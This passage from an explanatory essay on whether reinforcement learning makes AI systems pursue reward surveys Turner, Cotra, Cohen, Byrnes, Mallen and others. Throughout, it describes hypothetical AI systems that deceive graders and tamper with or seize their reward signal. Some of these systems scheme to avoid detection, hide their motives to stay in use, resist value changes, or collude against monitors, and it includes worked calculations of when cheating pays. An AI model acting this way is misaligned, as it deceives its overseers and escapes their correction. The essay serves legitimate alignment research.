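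The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan applied the argument to human approval in a story that Turner checked and accepted as an illustration of his views. In the story, an agent gets a reward of 1 when a person approves of its actions and 0 otherwise. For a while, honest and considerate behaviour earns approval, so the agent becomes motivated to be honest and considerate. It then becomes clever enough to realise that it could trick the person and that training would reinforce the trick. It avoids tricks because it does not want to become an agent that seeks approval by any means.

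Filan himself has doubts about the story. He thinks training in a complicated environment should reinforce the habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, and he expects this habit to lead the agent towards subtle manipulation. Turner replied that an agent would learn to avoid experiments that threatened its present values. The story also requires the agent to acquire its honest motives before it learns to deceive, but graders can make mistakes from the start of training, as they did with the simulated claw.

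Even if the argument succeeds, a system may still want to control its reward button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, remarks that an AI would probably want this control to stop others from changing its values in ways it did not endorse. Pope classes this as seeking power, not reward. A robot that seized the button to protect its interest in rubbish would be as hard to correct as one that seized it for reward. Filan's agent would have a similar motive to resist if its developers tried to train away something it valued.

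### Systems that plan

In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards it receives. Model-based methods instead use a model of how the world responds to compare possible plans. Turner expects the main lessons to carry over to other methods, but thinks the choice of method could strongly affect which goals a system learns.

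Even the narrower scope covers much of the training of AI assistants. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), policy gradient methods popularised this kind of training for language models. These methods include PPO and the newer, related GRPO, which compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt and needs no critic (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

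Turner accepts one clear exception, AIXI. This is a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, and no real computer could run it. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill people and then wirehead forever, unless its reward were something like a constant. But AIXI seeks reward because it is defined to do so, and Turner knows of no reason to think that real systems trained by reinforcement learning become more like AIXI as they improve.

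Branwen thinks the exceptions include the systems that matter most. An algorithm that searches through possible futures and picks the one with the most reward is trying to get reward, and Turner agrees when the search uses the reward itself. They disagree about AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go. It combines a search through possible moves with a network that estimates how good each position is. Turner argues that the network may have learned to value something that went along with winning in the past, such as capturing pieces, so the whole system need not be aiming at reward. Branwen replies that searching further corrects such errors, because the search eventually reaches the end of the game and the actual result. He points out that such programs, when ahead, will sacrifice pieces to make victory more certain.

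AlphaZero searches only over legal moves and can get the reward for winning only by winning, so it is not a test of whether a system would choose reward without doing the task. A planner whose model of the world included the computer that stored its score could also consider changing the score directly.

Branwen also argues that model-free training can itself produce a system that pursues reward. In his example, a simple network learns to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. If someone swaps the levers after training, the network keeps choosing left. A second network also receives a record of its recent rewards, and its training includes many such swaps. If the levers are swapped after its training, it switches to the other lever after perhaps five failures, even though its parameters no longer change. It can do this because it has learned a procedure for finding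 the reward. Branwen argues that a model-free algorithm can likewise create a planner that pursues reward.

This example weakens any general rule based on the type of algorithm, including the one in Turner's note. How far it applies to assistants depends on what they can observe. The second network receives its past rewards as input, whereas a language model trained in the standard way does not receive its score while it writes. But it may receive something close to a score, such as the results of tests its code has to pass.

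Branwen goes further and argues that language models do optimize reward, because they have learned from a vast amount of text by people who plan. He cites the models' reward hacking as evidence, but a narrow habit of making tests pass could produce the same hacking. Branwen also accepts that a model-based method can produce a system that does not pursue reward, and that the outcome depends on the details of the system, its data and its training.

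### How strong a conclusion the argument supports

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the restatement of the disaster argument described earlier, agrees with much of Turner's reasoning. He had already argued that the examples drawn from a reward function in training shape a system's motives, and that the function itself does not define them. He concluded that researchers should worry less about the extremes of a reward function, because they never come up in training.

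Ngo thinks Turner states the case far too strongly. *Reward is not the optimization target* advises researchers to stop looking for rewards that would be safe to maximize and to concentrate on building good patterns of thought inside the system. Ngo replies that better rewards are one of the few available ways to do that. If developers reward a system for lying, for example, they should expect it to become less honest. Turner answers that a change to the reward is an improvement only if it produces better thinking, and that he has little idea how to predict whether it will.

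Ngo also questions how sharply Turner can separate wanting reward as a means from wanting it as an end. The boundary is often unclear in people, so Ngo finds it plausible that a system likely to value reward as a means could also come to value it for its own sake. He thinks there is good reason to take the possibility of reward optimizers seriously, because training reinforces policies for getting high reward. But he thinks Cotra's case for a takeover is too strong, because the effects she describes might appear only in systems well above human ability.

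Turner says that an agent won't try to maximize reward. Byrnes would say instead that it "won't necessarily" do so, and most of the evidence supports his wording. Turner's own conclusion sometimes comes close to this, as when he writes that nobody can rule out agents that strongly value reward, but that they are not the inevitable result of training.

Even the weaker form of the argument undermines premise 2 of the disaster argument, that the system comes to want the approval signal. The update formula does not guarantee this, and in CoinRun, training instilled a different goal. Anyone defending the premise needs further reasons to expect a desire for approval, such as what the system knows about its graders or how often they make mistakes.

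The argument does not show that the goal a system learns instead of reward will be safe. The CoinRun agent pursued neither reward nor the coin. Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation can do more damage than one that loses its abilities there, because it can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad results. In training on approval, many things accompany a high score, and the policy gradient alone does not single out people's satisfaction as the one the system will come to pursue.

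## Why the learned goal might be ordinary human satisfaction

The CoinRun agent started training with random parameters and no concept of a coin, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on many descriptions of people who feel helped, disappointed, flattered or content. Some researchers infer that approval training is likely to give such a model a goal that people would recognise, perhaps the goal of satisfying them.

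One premise is that training updates mostly build on concepts a network already has. Pretraining supplies detailed concepts of being helped, pleased or content, and a model usually has to use them to write an answer that people approve of. Training on approval may therefore teach the model to pursue people's satisfaction rather than the score, which it doesn't see while it writes.

### Concepts that come before the reward

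If a network already has a concept of what would help the person it is talking to, a small gradient update that gives this concept more influence can improve thousands of different answers. Building a new concept would require many parameters to change together before any answer got better.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) measured how early in pretraining a language model forms concepts of character traits. The researchers had 17 saved copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B, each from a different point in pretraining, write about a character with a certain trait, such as sycophancy (agreeing with people whether or not they are right), and about a character with the opposite trait. They used the average difference in the network's internal activity between the two as a direction for the trait. Adding this direction to the activity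 while a model writes, called steering, should strengthen the trait. Usable directions first appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, although the humour direction was still weak at the end. Directions from early pretraining also steered the finished assistant.

Models have similar directions for emotions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotion in the activity of pretrained models as accurately as in the assistants built from them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking a painkiller and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams but kept the user sounding equally pleased, activity along the "terrified" direction rose, most sharply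 just before the reply. The model could therefore distinguish how pleased a person sounds from how well the person is doing. It would need that distinction to pursue people's actual satisfaction and not just signs of pleasure.

A model usually draws on such concepts when it writes a reply that the user welcomes. To comfort someone who has just lost a job, it has to estimate how the person feels and what would help. Sofroniew and colleagues tested eight messages for which they expected the mood of the reply to differ from the user's. In all eight, activity along the "loving" direction was higher at the start of the reply than at the end of the user's message.

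But raters also welcome replies that are polite, confident or in agreement with them, and a rater who enjoys agreement will reward flattery. Pretraining teaches a model what a flatterer is as well as what a helper is. Steering OLMo-3 towards sycophancy became less effective after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Preference data can evidently weaken flattery, but data from raters who prefer flattery could strengthen it.

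### Carlsmith's reply to the claim that AI motives will be alien

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores. They also argue that a very powerful system with such drives would create a world of no value to people. They too compare training to natural selection.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, replied in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, but AI systems learn concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early in their development. He argues that these concepts can therefore shape the systems' goals.

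Carlsmith also cites as evidence that fairly basic training on human feedback has produced assistants that mostly behave well, even in situations unlike their training. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task, being helpful or staying in operation. He complains that many worried researchers treat alarming incidents as evidence that alignment is hard without counting the absence of more incidents as evidence that it is easy.

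He does not conclude that AI motives are human. He warns that interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, may mostly find the concepts that people can recognise. He also thinks it quite plausible that a full understanding of current systems would reveal very strange motives.

Carlsmith's main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that safety does not require human-like motives. An image classifier can be reliable enough for everyday use even if it can be fooled by altered images that wouldn't fool a person. Similarly, an AI with odd motives could be safe if it refused every actual chance to seize power. This argument could hold even if no AI system ever wanted people to be satisfied, but Carlsmith thinks relying on the argument for systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

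### The Assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more specific account of how training could turn human concepts into motives. To predict how a story or an online discussion will continue, a model has to represent what the people in it believe and want, and in doing so it learns to portray many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each rewarded answer is evidence about who the Assistant is, and training makes the model portray the sort of character who would give that answer, including that character's other traits and wants.

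This would explain some surprising results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly puts flaws in code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more plausible. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the effect disappeared, because a helpful person might also write insecure code when asked.

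A simplified version of the account treats training as updating the odds on which character the Assistant is. Suppose a pretrained model starts with odds of 20 to 1 that the Assistant is someone who wants users to be well served rather than someone who wants to be liked. A sound, friendly answer that both characters are equally likely to write leaves the odds unchanged. Raters then approve a flattering mistake that the second character is ten times as likely to make, and the odds fall to 2 to 1. After they approve another such mistake, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the character who wants to be liked. Marks and colleagues think real training is not this simple. But if the account is roughly right, approval training produces a desire for people's satisfaction only if the answers that raters approve mostly suit a character who has that desire.

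*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides further evidence that assistants take on traits from human characters. It trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of the stories, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. In other experiments, it picked up more quirks from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. Because the stories contained no AI characters, the results may conflict with the exact form of the persona selection model, but they support the broader idea that an assistant resembles the people it has learned to portray.

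An assistant may inherit some unwelcome traits. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many people's characters may value things its developers never intended. Unwelcome traits can also come from fictional AIs. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in stories of AI takeover.

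A drive could also form outside any character. Marks and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The network might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters until it finds one that engages the user. Every character might sincerely want to help, yet the system as a whole would pursue engagement. If the company trained the assistant on user ratings instead, the system would pursue approval. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude and think it might fail in situations very different from training.

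They also expect that much more reinforcement learning would make motives unrelated to any character more likely to develop, though they did not think their account became less accurate as this training grew in 2025. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) argues that even if the account is correct now, it offers little safety later. No real person or AI described in the pretraining text is far more intelligent than people, so a model that reached that level would have to extrapolate the Assistant's values through a process unlike human growth. One commenter replies that the motives formed earlier in training would mostly persist, because the model would not suddenly have to guess how a superintelligent character behaves.

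### What the same model knows about graders

Pretraining text also describes rewards, raters and tests, which undermines an argument Turner made in 2022. He reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started seeking it early in reinforcement learning. At that stage the system would not know what reward was, so it would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Similarly, people come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. Turner withdraws the argument in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He had mostly been thinking about robots that learn from a reward button, and had not realised that language models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins.

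Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so training can reinforce a line of thought as well as an answer. Suppose an assistant begins each task by thinking about either what the user needs or what the rater likes. If it thinks about the rater once in 100,000 tasks, it will probably never do so over 31,000 training prompts, and training will have no such thought to reinforce. If pretraining has raised the probability to 5%, the assistant will think about the rater roughly 1,550 times, assuming the rate stays constant. Under the update formula, with the earlier example's baseline of 0.5 and step size of 1, a single thought about the rater that leads to a reward of 1 raises the probability of such thoughts from 5% to about 12%.

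Training also rewards thoughts about the user, which are 19 times as common as thoughts about the rater. If both kinds of thought lead to equally good scores, the updates cancel out on average. Thoughts about the rater tend to become more common only if they lead to better scores, which could happen when raters make predictable mistakes.

Turner gives three reasons for thinking reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. First, training can now reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. Second, pretraining text contains a stereotype of clever AIs that always chase reward, and a model that comes to see itself as a clever AI may act the same way. Third, he thinks aligning language models has proved much easier than he expected, so developers could probably make a model put reward first by telling or training it to.

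He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer, and has published criteria for judging whether this prediction fails. A commenter on his essay doubts that anyone really expects an AI to care about literal reward.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3 and some newer models reasoned more about scoring and oversight as reinforcement learning progressed. But Turner warns that a model that mentions reward in its reasoning may not want it for its own sake. The model may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, imitating text about AIs, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

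A comment on *RL creates split personas* cites an August 2026 Anthropic risk report in which Claude Opus 4.8 became very reward-seeking after training on many kinds of reward hacking. Unlike the model trained on insecure code, it did not become broadly malicious. The concept of a grader can therefore come to guide an assistant's behaviour, at least when developers reward cheating.

### Understanding happiness and pursuing it

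A system could understand what satisfies people and still pursue something else. Soares made this objection in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023) to people who thought a smarter AI would cause less trouble because it would understand what we mean by "make people happy". He agrees that it would probably understand this, and says that even GPT-4 could explain why drugging people does not count. The difficulty is making the system pursue the concept it understands. A system rewarded for making people happy might separately learn what people mean by happiness, but still act on a different goal that had matched happiness in training. Soares adds that the system might have no single goal of this kind, only a balance of several drives that happened to make people happy during training.

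Con artists need an accurate idea of what would please their victims, but they want the money. Likewise, an assistant that wanted high ratings would have to predict what satisfies people, so it would use the concept of satisfaction in every approved answer without having satisfaction as its goal. The inference from pretraining is weakest here because it assumes that training will make a system want what its concepts describe, when the system may only be using them to make predictions.

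Experiments show that concepts from human text can affect a model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used the choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity's description raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, the model would then choose that activity about 77% of the time over one it had previously tied with. Steering with the "hostile" direction lowered the rating by 303 points. Another *Story Imprinting* experiment trained an assistant on stories in which a character's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, although the character never said so and gave good advice about them. After this training, the assistant chose spreadsheet tasks less often.

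These experiments show that a model can acquire preferences from human concepts, but neither tested whether it wants users to be satisfied. Preferences can even appear when the model is writing the user's message. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that promised a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model gave the two results roughly equal chances. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that the bias appeared in one version of OLMo 3 during training on preferred and rejected answers, but at no stage in the version trained to reason at length. This preference evidently depends on the details of training, and pretraining alone does not guarantee it.

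Choices that separate satisfaction from approval would be better evidence that a system pursues satisfaction. Højmark and colleagues stress that models can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons, so they reversed a model's beliefs about what graders and users prefer. A system that wanted users to be satisfied should side with them under either set of beliefs, including on work that nobody would score. Persistence would also be evidence. An assistant that wanted a shop's accounts to be right would go back to fix an error nobody had noticed, and would try another method if the first repair failed. Careful habits could explain a good first attempt, but would be less likely to explain a search for new methods.

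A system with an unrelated goal might pass these tests if it recognised them. Researchers could avoid this problem by changing the model's internal estimate of how satisfied the user will be, while leaving its estimate of the grader's verdict unchanged. If its choices followed the changed estimate, satisfaction would be guiding them directly. Researchers would first have to find both estimates inside the network. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker, but they also looked for a lasting record of one character's emotional state and did not find a convincing one.

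## Arguments that a capable system would aim at the grader after all

Pretraining gives a language model concepts of both what satisfies users and what pleases graders, and reinforcement learning could strengthen either. Ajeya Cotra, Michael Cohen, Steven Byrnes and Alex Mallen have each given reasons to expect that a capable system would aim at its grader, or at something equally worrying. Their arguments concern different kinds of system, so an objection that works against one argument may fail against another.

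### When deceit scores higher than honesty

Cotra starts from three premises:

- On some training tasks, graders give deceitful work a higher score than honest work.
- A system able to do scientific research will understand its graders well enough to recognise many of these tasks.
- Training favours whichever strategy scores higher overall.

Ajeya Cotra concludes that training will push a system like Alex, her hypothetical model, to "play the training game". She means that the system will make its behaviour look as good as possible to the people who score it, and knowingly ignore what they want whenever that raises the score.

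Cotra illustrates how graders go wrong by imagining the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score higher by hiding the discovery than by announcing it. She would be very surprised if a modern company's graders had no similar blind spots.

Better-informed graders would not remove the problem. In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra considers a scheme in which Alex talks to young children while older children score its honesty, then talks to the older children while teenagers score it, and so on. Alex might learn to be honest with everyone in case someone better informed was watching. But it would know the company could not keep finding better-informed people forever. It could behave as if the best-informed people available were always scoring it, and deceive them where they were wrong.

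Even a slight advantage in score can make an assistant think about the rater much more often over many tasks. Suppose an assistant begins 5% of its tasks by thinking about the rater and the rest by thinking about the user. Both approaches score 1 on 99 tasks out of 100, but on the remaining task the rater makes a mistake and only thinking about the rater scores 1. Under the update formula for a short list of actions, with a step size of 1 and the average score as the baseline, the average update raises the share of tasks begun by thinking about the rater to 50% after about 1,200 tasks. If the rater errs on one task in 1,000, this takes about 12,000 tasks. The calculation leaves out every influence on training except the score.

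Those other influences are the main reason to doubt Cotra's argument, because training does not always find the strategy that scores highest. Some people have suggested to her that honesty might be easier to learn than deceit, since people find it tiring to keep up a lie. Cotra replies that most people rarely stand to gain much by lying, and that those who do, such as undercover agents, often keep up the lie successfully. Others have suggested that Alex might learn that cheating is wrong while it is still bad at it, just as children who get caught stealing often grow up to be adults who don't steal. Cotra answers that Alex might just as well learn a different early lesson, such as to be curious, and that steady rewards for deceit would probably weaken any aversion to it. She also doubts the comparison with a child, because a pretrained model may already have read many papers about reward.

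Cotra says she would change her mind if researchers could, for example, take a pretrained model that can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it would approach purple ones instead. They would have to make such predictions correctly many times, in different areas. CoinRun does not qualify, because the agent lost no reward in training by going right. Mallen and Shlegeris come closer with their view that many current models never learn some kinds of cheating that would earn reward, because they never try them. That would be a predictable way for training to fall short of the highest score, but it may not last. Cotra points out that if a system exploits a security hole even once, the reward strengthens whatever inclination led it to try.

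Developers who catch a system cheating can punish it with a low score. Cotra thinks this would mostly make the system more careful. Suppose a cheat gains 1 point if nobody notices and loses 10 if somebody does. Cheating raises the expected score whenever the chance of going unnoticed is above about 91%. If the penalty is 100 points, the chance has to be above 99%. A system that cannot judge its chances this well does better by staying honest, so punishment may work for as long as graders understand the situation better than the system does. Cotra expects Alex to eventually understand it better than they do. Alex might find a security flaw by using knowledge of computer hardware that Magma's engineers lack, and could be fairly confident that they had not planted the flaw as a trap. A sufficiently quick takeover would be the safest way to cheat, since nobody could lower the scores afterwards.

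Cotra finds it very plausible that Alex would not value reward itself. In that case, she compares its many copies to an alien species with its own desires, whose minds people keep reshaping to suit themselves. Whatever the species wanted, it would probably do better without that control. Alex might want to help people, but simply being helpful would have earned less than the maximum reward. A helpful Alex would therefore have had to play the training game as ruthlessly as an Alex with any other goal, so training would not have favored the goal of helping. Cotra does think this goal is more likely than a random one such as making paperclips, because it would have raised reward early on, before Alex understood its situation. However, a drive to finish tasks quickly would also have raised reward at that stage.

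This part of her case requires Alex to have ambitions that human control would frustrate, but it no longer requires Alex to aim at the grader. An assistant with only habits tied to particular tasks would have little use for freedom from that control.

### Testing what the reward is about

Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent that plans in an unfamiliar environment and learns from its observations what its goal is. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using a box that displays how good the world is and a camera that reads the display. Two explanations fit every reward the agent has received. Reward could be the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number that reaches the camera, which he calls the proximal model.

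The agent can find out which model is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, so it will discard the distal model. It will then have reason to control and defend the camera.

An agent that wants reward will make this test if it expects to gain by it. Suppose honest work brings 0.6 per step. A step spent on the test brings 1 if the proximal model is right and 0 if the distal model is right, and an agent that has confirmed the proximal model can collect 1 at every later step. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of q and has N steps left, the expected gain from testing is

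$$0.4\,qN - 0.6\,(1 - q)$$

The test is worth running if the agent has at least 149 steps left when q is 1%, or about 1.5 billion steps left when q is one in a billion. This calculation leaves out the risk that people notice the test and switch the agent off.

Cohen sets out five assumptions in the interview. *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, Towards AI's summary of the research, adds the last one in the table below. Turner's argument conflicts with some of these assumptions but not others.

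| Assumption | Does Turner's argument reject it? |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Partly: it may be able to, but training need not make it treat reward as information about its goal |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of a test | Partly: it may plan well, but for something other than reward |
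| It has no very strong initial bias towards the distal model | Yes: training can produce a system that simply cares about the task |
| Testing is cheap | Partly: a test that could change what the system cares about is costly by its present values |
| Some course of action would let it secure its reward | No |
| An advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | No |

Cohen thinks that much of his disagreement with Turner's view is about words. He would say that a chess program is convinced reward comes from winning, where someone else would say that it just wants to win. He prefers his wording because it shows how strong a bias the program needs. He accepts that a chess program has this bias. To suspect that reward came from somewhere else, it would need the much more complicated hypothesis that it is on a planet where a computer records the result, and it could hardly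 test that hypothesis by making chess moves. An agent that works in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model is only slightly more complicated for it.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a capable system would start with a strong bias towards the intended goal. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that it would. Under a formal version of Occam's razor, policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions. An idealised learner that imitates people and favours short descriptions would be slow to rule out such behaviour in new situations. A penalty for drifting away from the imitator, like the one Ouyang and colleagues used, would then be unlikely to prevent it. But an honest policy could be even simpler for a network, especially if pretraining had already given the network a detailed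 concept of helping people.

Cohen also argues that useful agents have to learn what their goal is while they work. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another must watch something, such as the score on the screen, to find out what counts as success, and it could tamper with whatever it watches. A chatbot might watch for a message from the user saying that the answer was perfect.

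However, a system can use an observation as evidence about its goal without making the observation the goal. A cook who asks a guest whether the soup needs salt wants to know about the soup, and gains nothing by pressuring the guest into saying no. Similarly, an assistant that wanted a shop's accounts to be right could treat the owner's thanks as evidence that they are. Cohen would say that this assistant has a strong bias toward caring about the accounts rather than the thanks, and he doubts that systems would have such a bias. Ordinary rewards could not have instilled it, because they are consistent with either goal, so it would have to come from pretraining or from the way networks learn.

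When the interviewer raised a case like CoinRun, Cohen replied that the agent should try one explanation and switch to another if no reward came. He thinks agents that cannot do this will be less capable. But this approach works only if the agent observes its reward, which a standard language model does not.

He answers the comparison with evolution by arguing that evolution is slow and can act only on lives that people have actually lived. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, which offer an easy way to have many descendants. A training program with a model of the world could simulate such situations and strengthen whatever behaviour would earn reward in them. That would bring a system closer to pursuing reward in general, although the program's model would need to be good enough to predict how behaviour could earn reward without accomplishing the task.

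### Reward as an addictive drug

Byrnes thinks one kind of reward-seeking system would be easy to build. He expects future AI to learn roughly as he believes the brain does. In such a system, a world model predicts a plan's result, and a value function estimates how good that result would be. The system chooses plans with high estimated value, and each new reward corrects the estimate. Turner limited his essay to methods without a world model, so this design lies outside its main scope.

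In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines programmers who connect the reward to a button on a wall and press it a few times while the system watches. A standard rule for correcting the value function is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \,\right]$$

The symbols mean the same as in value iteration, and α is again the step size. Here, s is the moment when someone reaches for the button. If pressing it brings a reward of 10 with nothing valuable afterward, and α is 0.5, the estimate rises from 0 to 5 after one press, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three.

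The system can then look for any plan that ends with someone reaching for the button, including plans it has never tried. In the earlier policy-gradient example, an assistant that had never seized its score got no reinforcement for doing so. In Byrnes's system, a few presses earned by honest work could make theft attractive if the world model predicted that theft would lead to more presses. He compares this to someone who enjoys a meal at a restaurant, then books a table, works out which bus to take and goes back.

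Byrnes expects such a system to do valuable work until it becomes able to manipulate people or seize the button. For example, its owner could give it $100,000 and promise to press the button if it returned $1 billion and nobody had found any wrongdoing a year later. He finds the details of what it would do with real power harder to predict, because its value function would be evaluating situations unlike any it had learned from. It might force people to press the button, drug them so that they wanted to, or build a robot to do it. He thinks it would probably want to remove most or all people, since they might interfere.

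Byrnes's account allows for an apparent counterexample, people who avoid addictive drugs even though they know the drugs would feel good. He says that a system has to experience the reward button a few times before it wants the button pressed, just as people become addicted by trying drugs and not by hearing about them. A system could foresee this effect and avoid the button, as Turner expects, but only if it had the choice. In Byrnes's example, the programmers press the button whether the system wants them to or not.

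A commenter on the essay suggests that a system might treat its craving for the button as foreign to its other goals and try to remove it, much as some addicts wish they could stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replies that addicts feel this way because they have many other drives. In his recipe, programmers turn off competing sources of motivation and reset the value function before they introduce the button. He likens the result to depression, in which everything a person used to enjoy loses its appeal, except that the button still appeals to the system.

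This reply works for a system that programmers have deliberately prepared, but approval training does not prepare assistants that way. Developers keep the concepts and tendencies a model acquired in pretraining, and the model does not see anyone assign its score. Byrnes himself considers a case in which the button is hidden and the reward arrives unseen after the system sends a good email. He thinks sending good emails would then feel satisfying, as eating does to a hungry person. He would still expect the system to seek power, but the comparison with drugs would no longer explain why it would aim at the grader.

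### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Byrnes makes another argument that applies to systems that cannot see a button. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (July 2025), he calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on what a system visibly does or on the state of the world. Reward models and software tests both qualify. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying. Since graders will miss some lies, Byrnes expects the system to learn to dislike getting caught.

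Cotra made a similar point about punishment, and Byrnes describes what the system would learn from it. He thinks the system would have separate concepts for breaking a rule and getting away with it, which it liked, and breaking a rule and getting caught, which it disliked. If developers punished the system for falling into a trap they had set, it would conclude that this had been a case of the second kind, and get better at spotting traps. Byrnes compares the system to a prisoner whom guards have punished for several failed escapes, but who would still leave the cell if a riot left the gates open and the guards dead.

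Byrnes argues that a system could learn to "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", even though "follow the rules" is simpler and training might therefore settle on it. He points out that existing systems already learn exceptions when those exceptions increase reward. A program that plays Pac-Man, for example, can learn to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue. He grants that simplicity could break a tie, but thinks that successful rule-breaking would be evidence against the simpler motive.

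Many people follow moral rules even when nobody is watching, although their parents must have missed some offences. Byrnes attributes this to human social instincts, which he argues are not behaviorist because the rewards they produce depend partly on what is going on in a person's own mind. He admits that he has not explained in detail why his argument would fail for such rewards. Until someone does, human honesty shows that learning from imperfect supervision can work, but not how to reproduce the result in a machine.

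Byrnes is cautious about applying the argument to the language models of 2025. He says they owed most of their abilities to pretraining, and their approval training was too weak and too focused on the short term to produce ambitious schemes. Training on tasks with checkable answers had already produced more lying and cheating, and he expects that much more of it would dilute the good behaviour models learn from human text. He also expects scheming even from a system that did not care about graders. A system that wanted to write excellent scientific papers, for example, could benefit from a secret copy of itself with its own money and computers.

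### Motives that lead to their own selection

Mallen's account allows for both Turner's prediction and Cotra's. His and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model focuses on whether a pattern of thought leads to actions that cause training to keep it. In their coding example, a thought leads the system to write a program, the program receives a score, and the resulting update strengthens the thought. The strengthened thought then influences the system in use, which has further effects in the world.

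A system can aim at any point on this chain. Fitness-seekers want influence over the system's behaviour in use, or something just before it on the chain, such as reward. Schemers want something later on the chain and seek that influence as a means to it. Mallen calls the third group kludges, which are mixtures of narrower drives, such as printing the answers that tests expect or agreeing with users. All three can fit training equally well.

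Writing for Redwood Research, Mallen argues that the outcome depends on what he calls implicit priors, meaning any other tendency of training to favour some motives. One such tendency may favour simpler motives. A single goal that applies to every task is strengthened on every task, whereas a drive to please users is strengthened only when there is a user to please. This favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. However, schemers also need to remember that they are seeking influence for the sake of something else, and to stop if it no longer serves that purpose. Training never requires this extra reasoning, so it may disappear, turning the schemer into a fitness-seeker.

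The argument from simplicity is far from conclusive, because wanting to do what people intend is also a single goal that applies to every task. Graders' mistakes put that goal at a disadvantage, but developers can reduce this disadvantage. In inoculation prompting, for example, they tell a model during training that it may cheat, so a model that exploits a faulty test can still be following instructions. Mallen mentions this technique when he says that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise.

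The danger from a fitness-seeker depends on what exactly it wants. One that wants reward in the current episode has little reason to attempt a takeover if the episode ends after a single short task, but it may have one if it regards its whole period of use as one episode. A narrower version cares only about the return on its current action, the quantity that basic policy-gradient methods use to reinforce that action:

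$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the only reward comes at the end and developers do not discount it, every action has the same return, and the two versions behave alike in ordinary tasks. Mallen thinks the narrower version might be safer, because a takeover would need many coordinated actions and this version would choose each action only for that action's own return.

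Mallen and Cohen also disagree about whether systems would help one another. Cohen expects two equally advanced agents to cooperate to secure both their rewards and to leave people out. Mallen thinks a system that wants only its own reward would usually report misbehaviour by a copy of itself that it was monitoring, because it would gain nothing by hiding it. He suggests that such monitors might have changed the ending of Cotra's story. The protection would weaken once attacks became too subtle for developers to recognise, because reporting them would no longer earn a reward. It would also weaken if the misbehaving copy convinced the monitor that it would reward the monitor later.

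Developers who notice a reward-seeker can train against the signs that revealed it. Mallen warns that this may produce an influence-seeker, which would hide its motives because it gives up immediate reward when necessary to stay in use. Competition makes the danger worse because a company whose models keep turning out visibly misaligned may have to choose between using one anyway, training away the warning signs, and falling behind its rivals.

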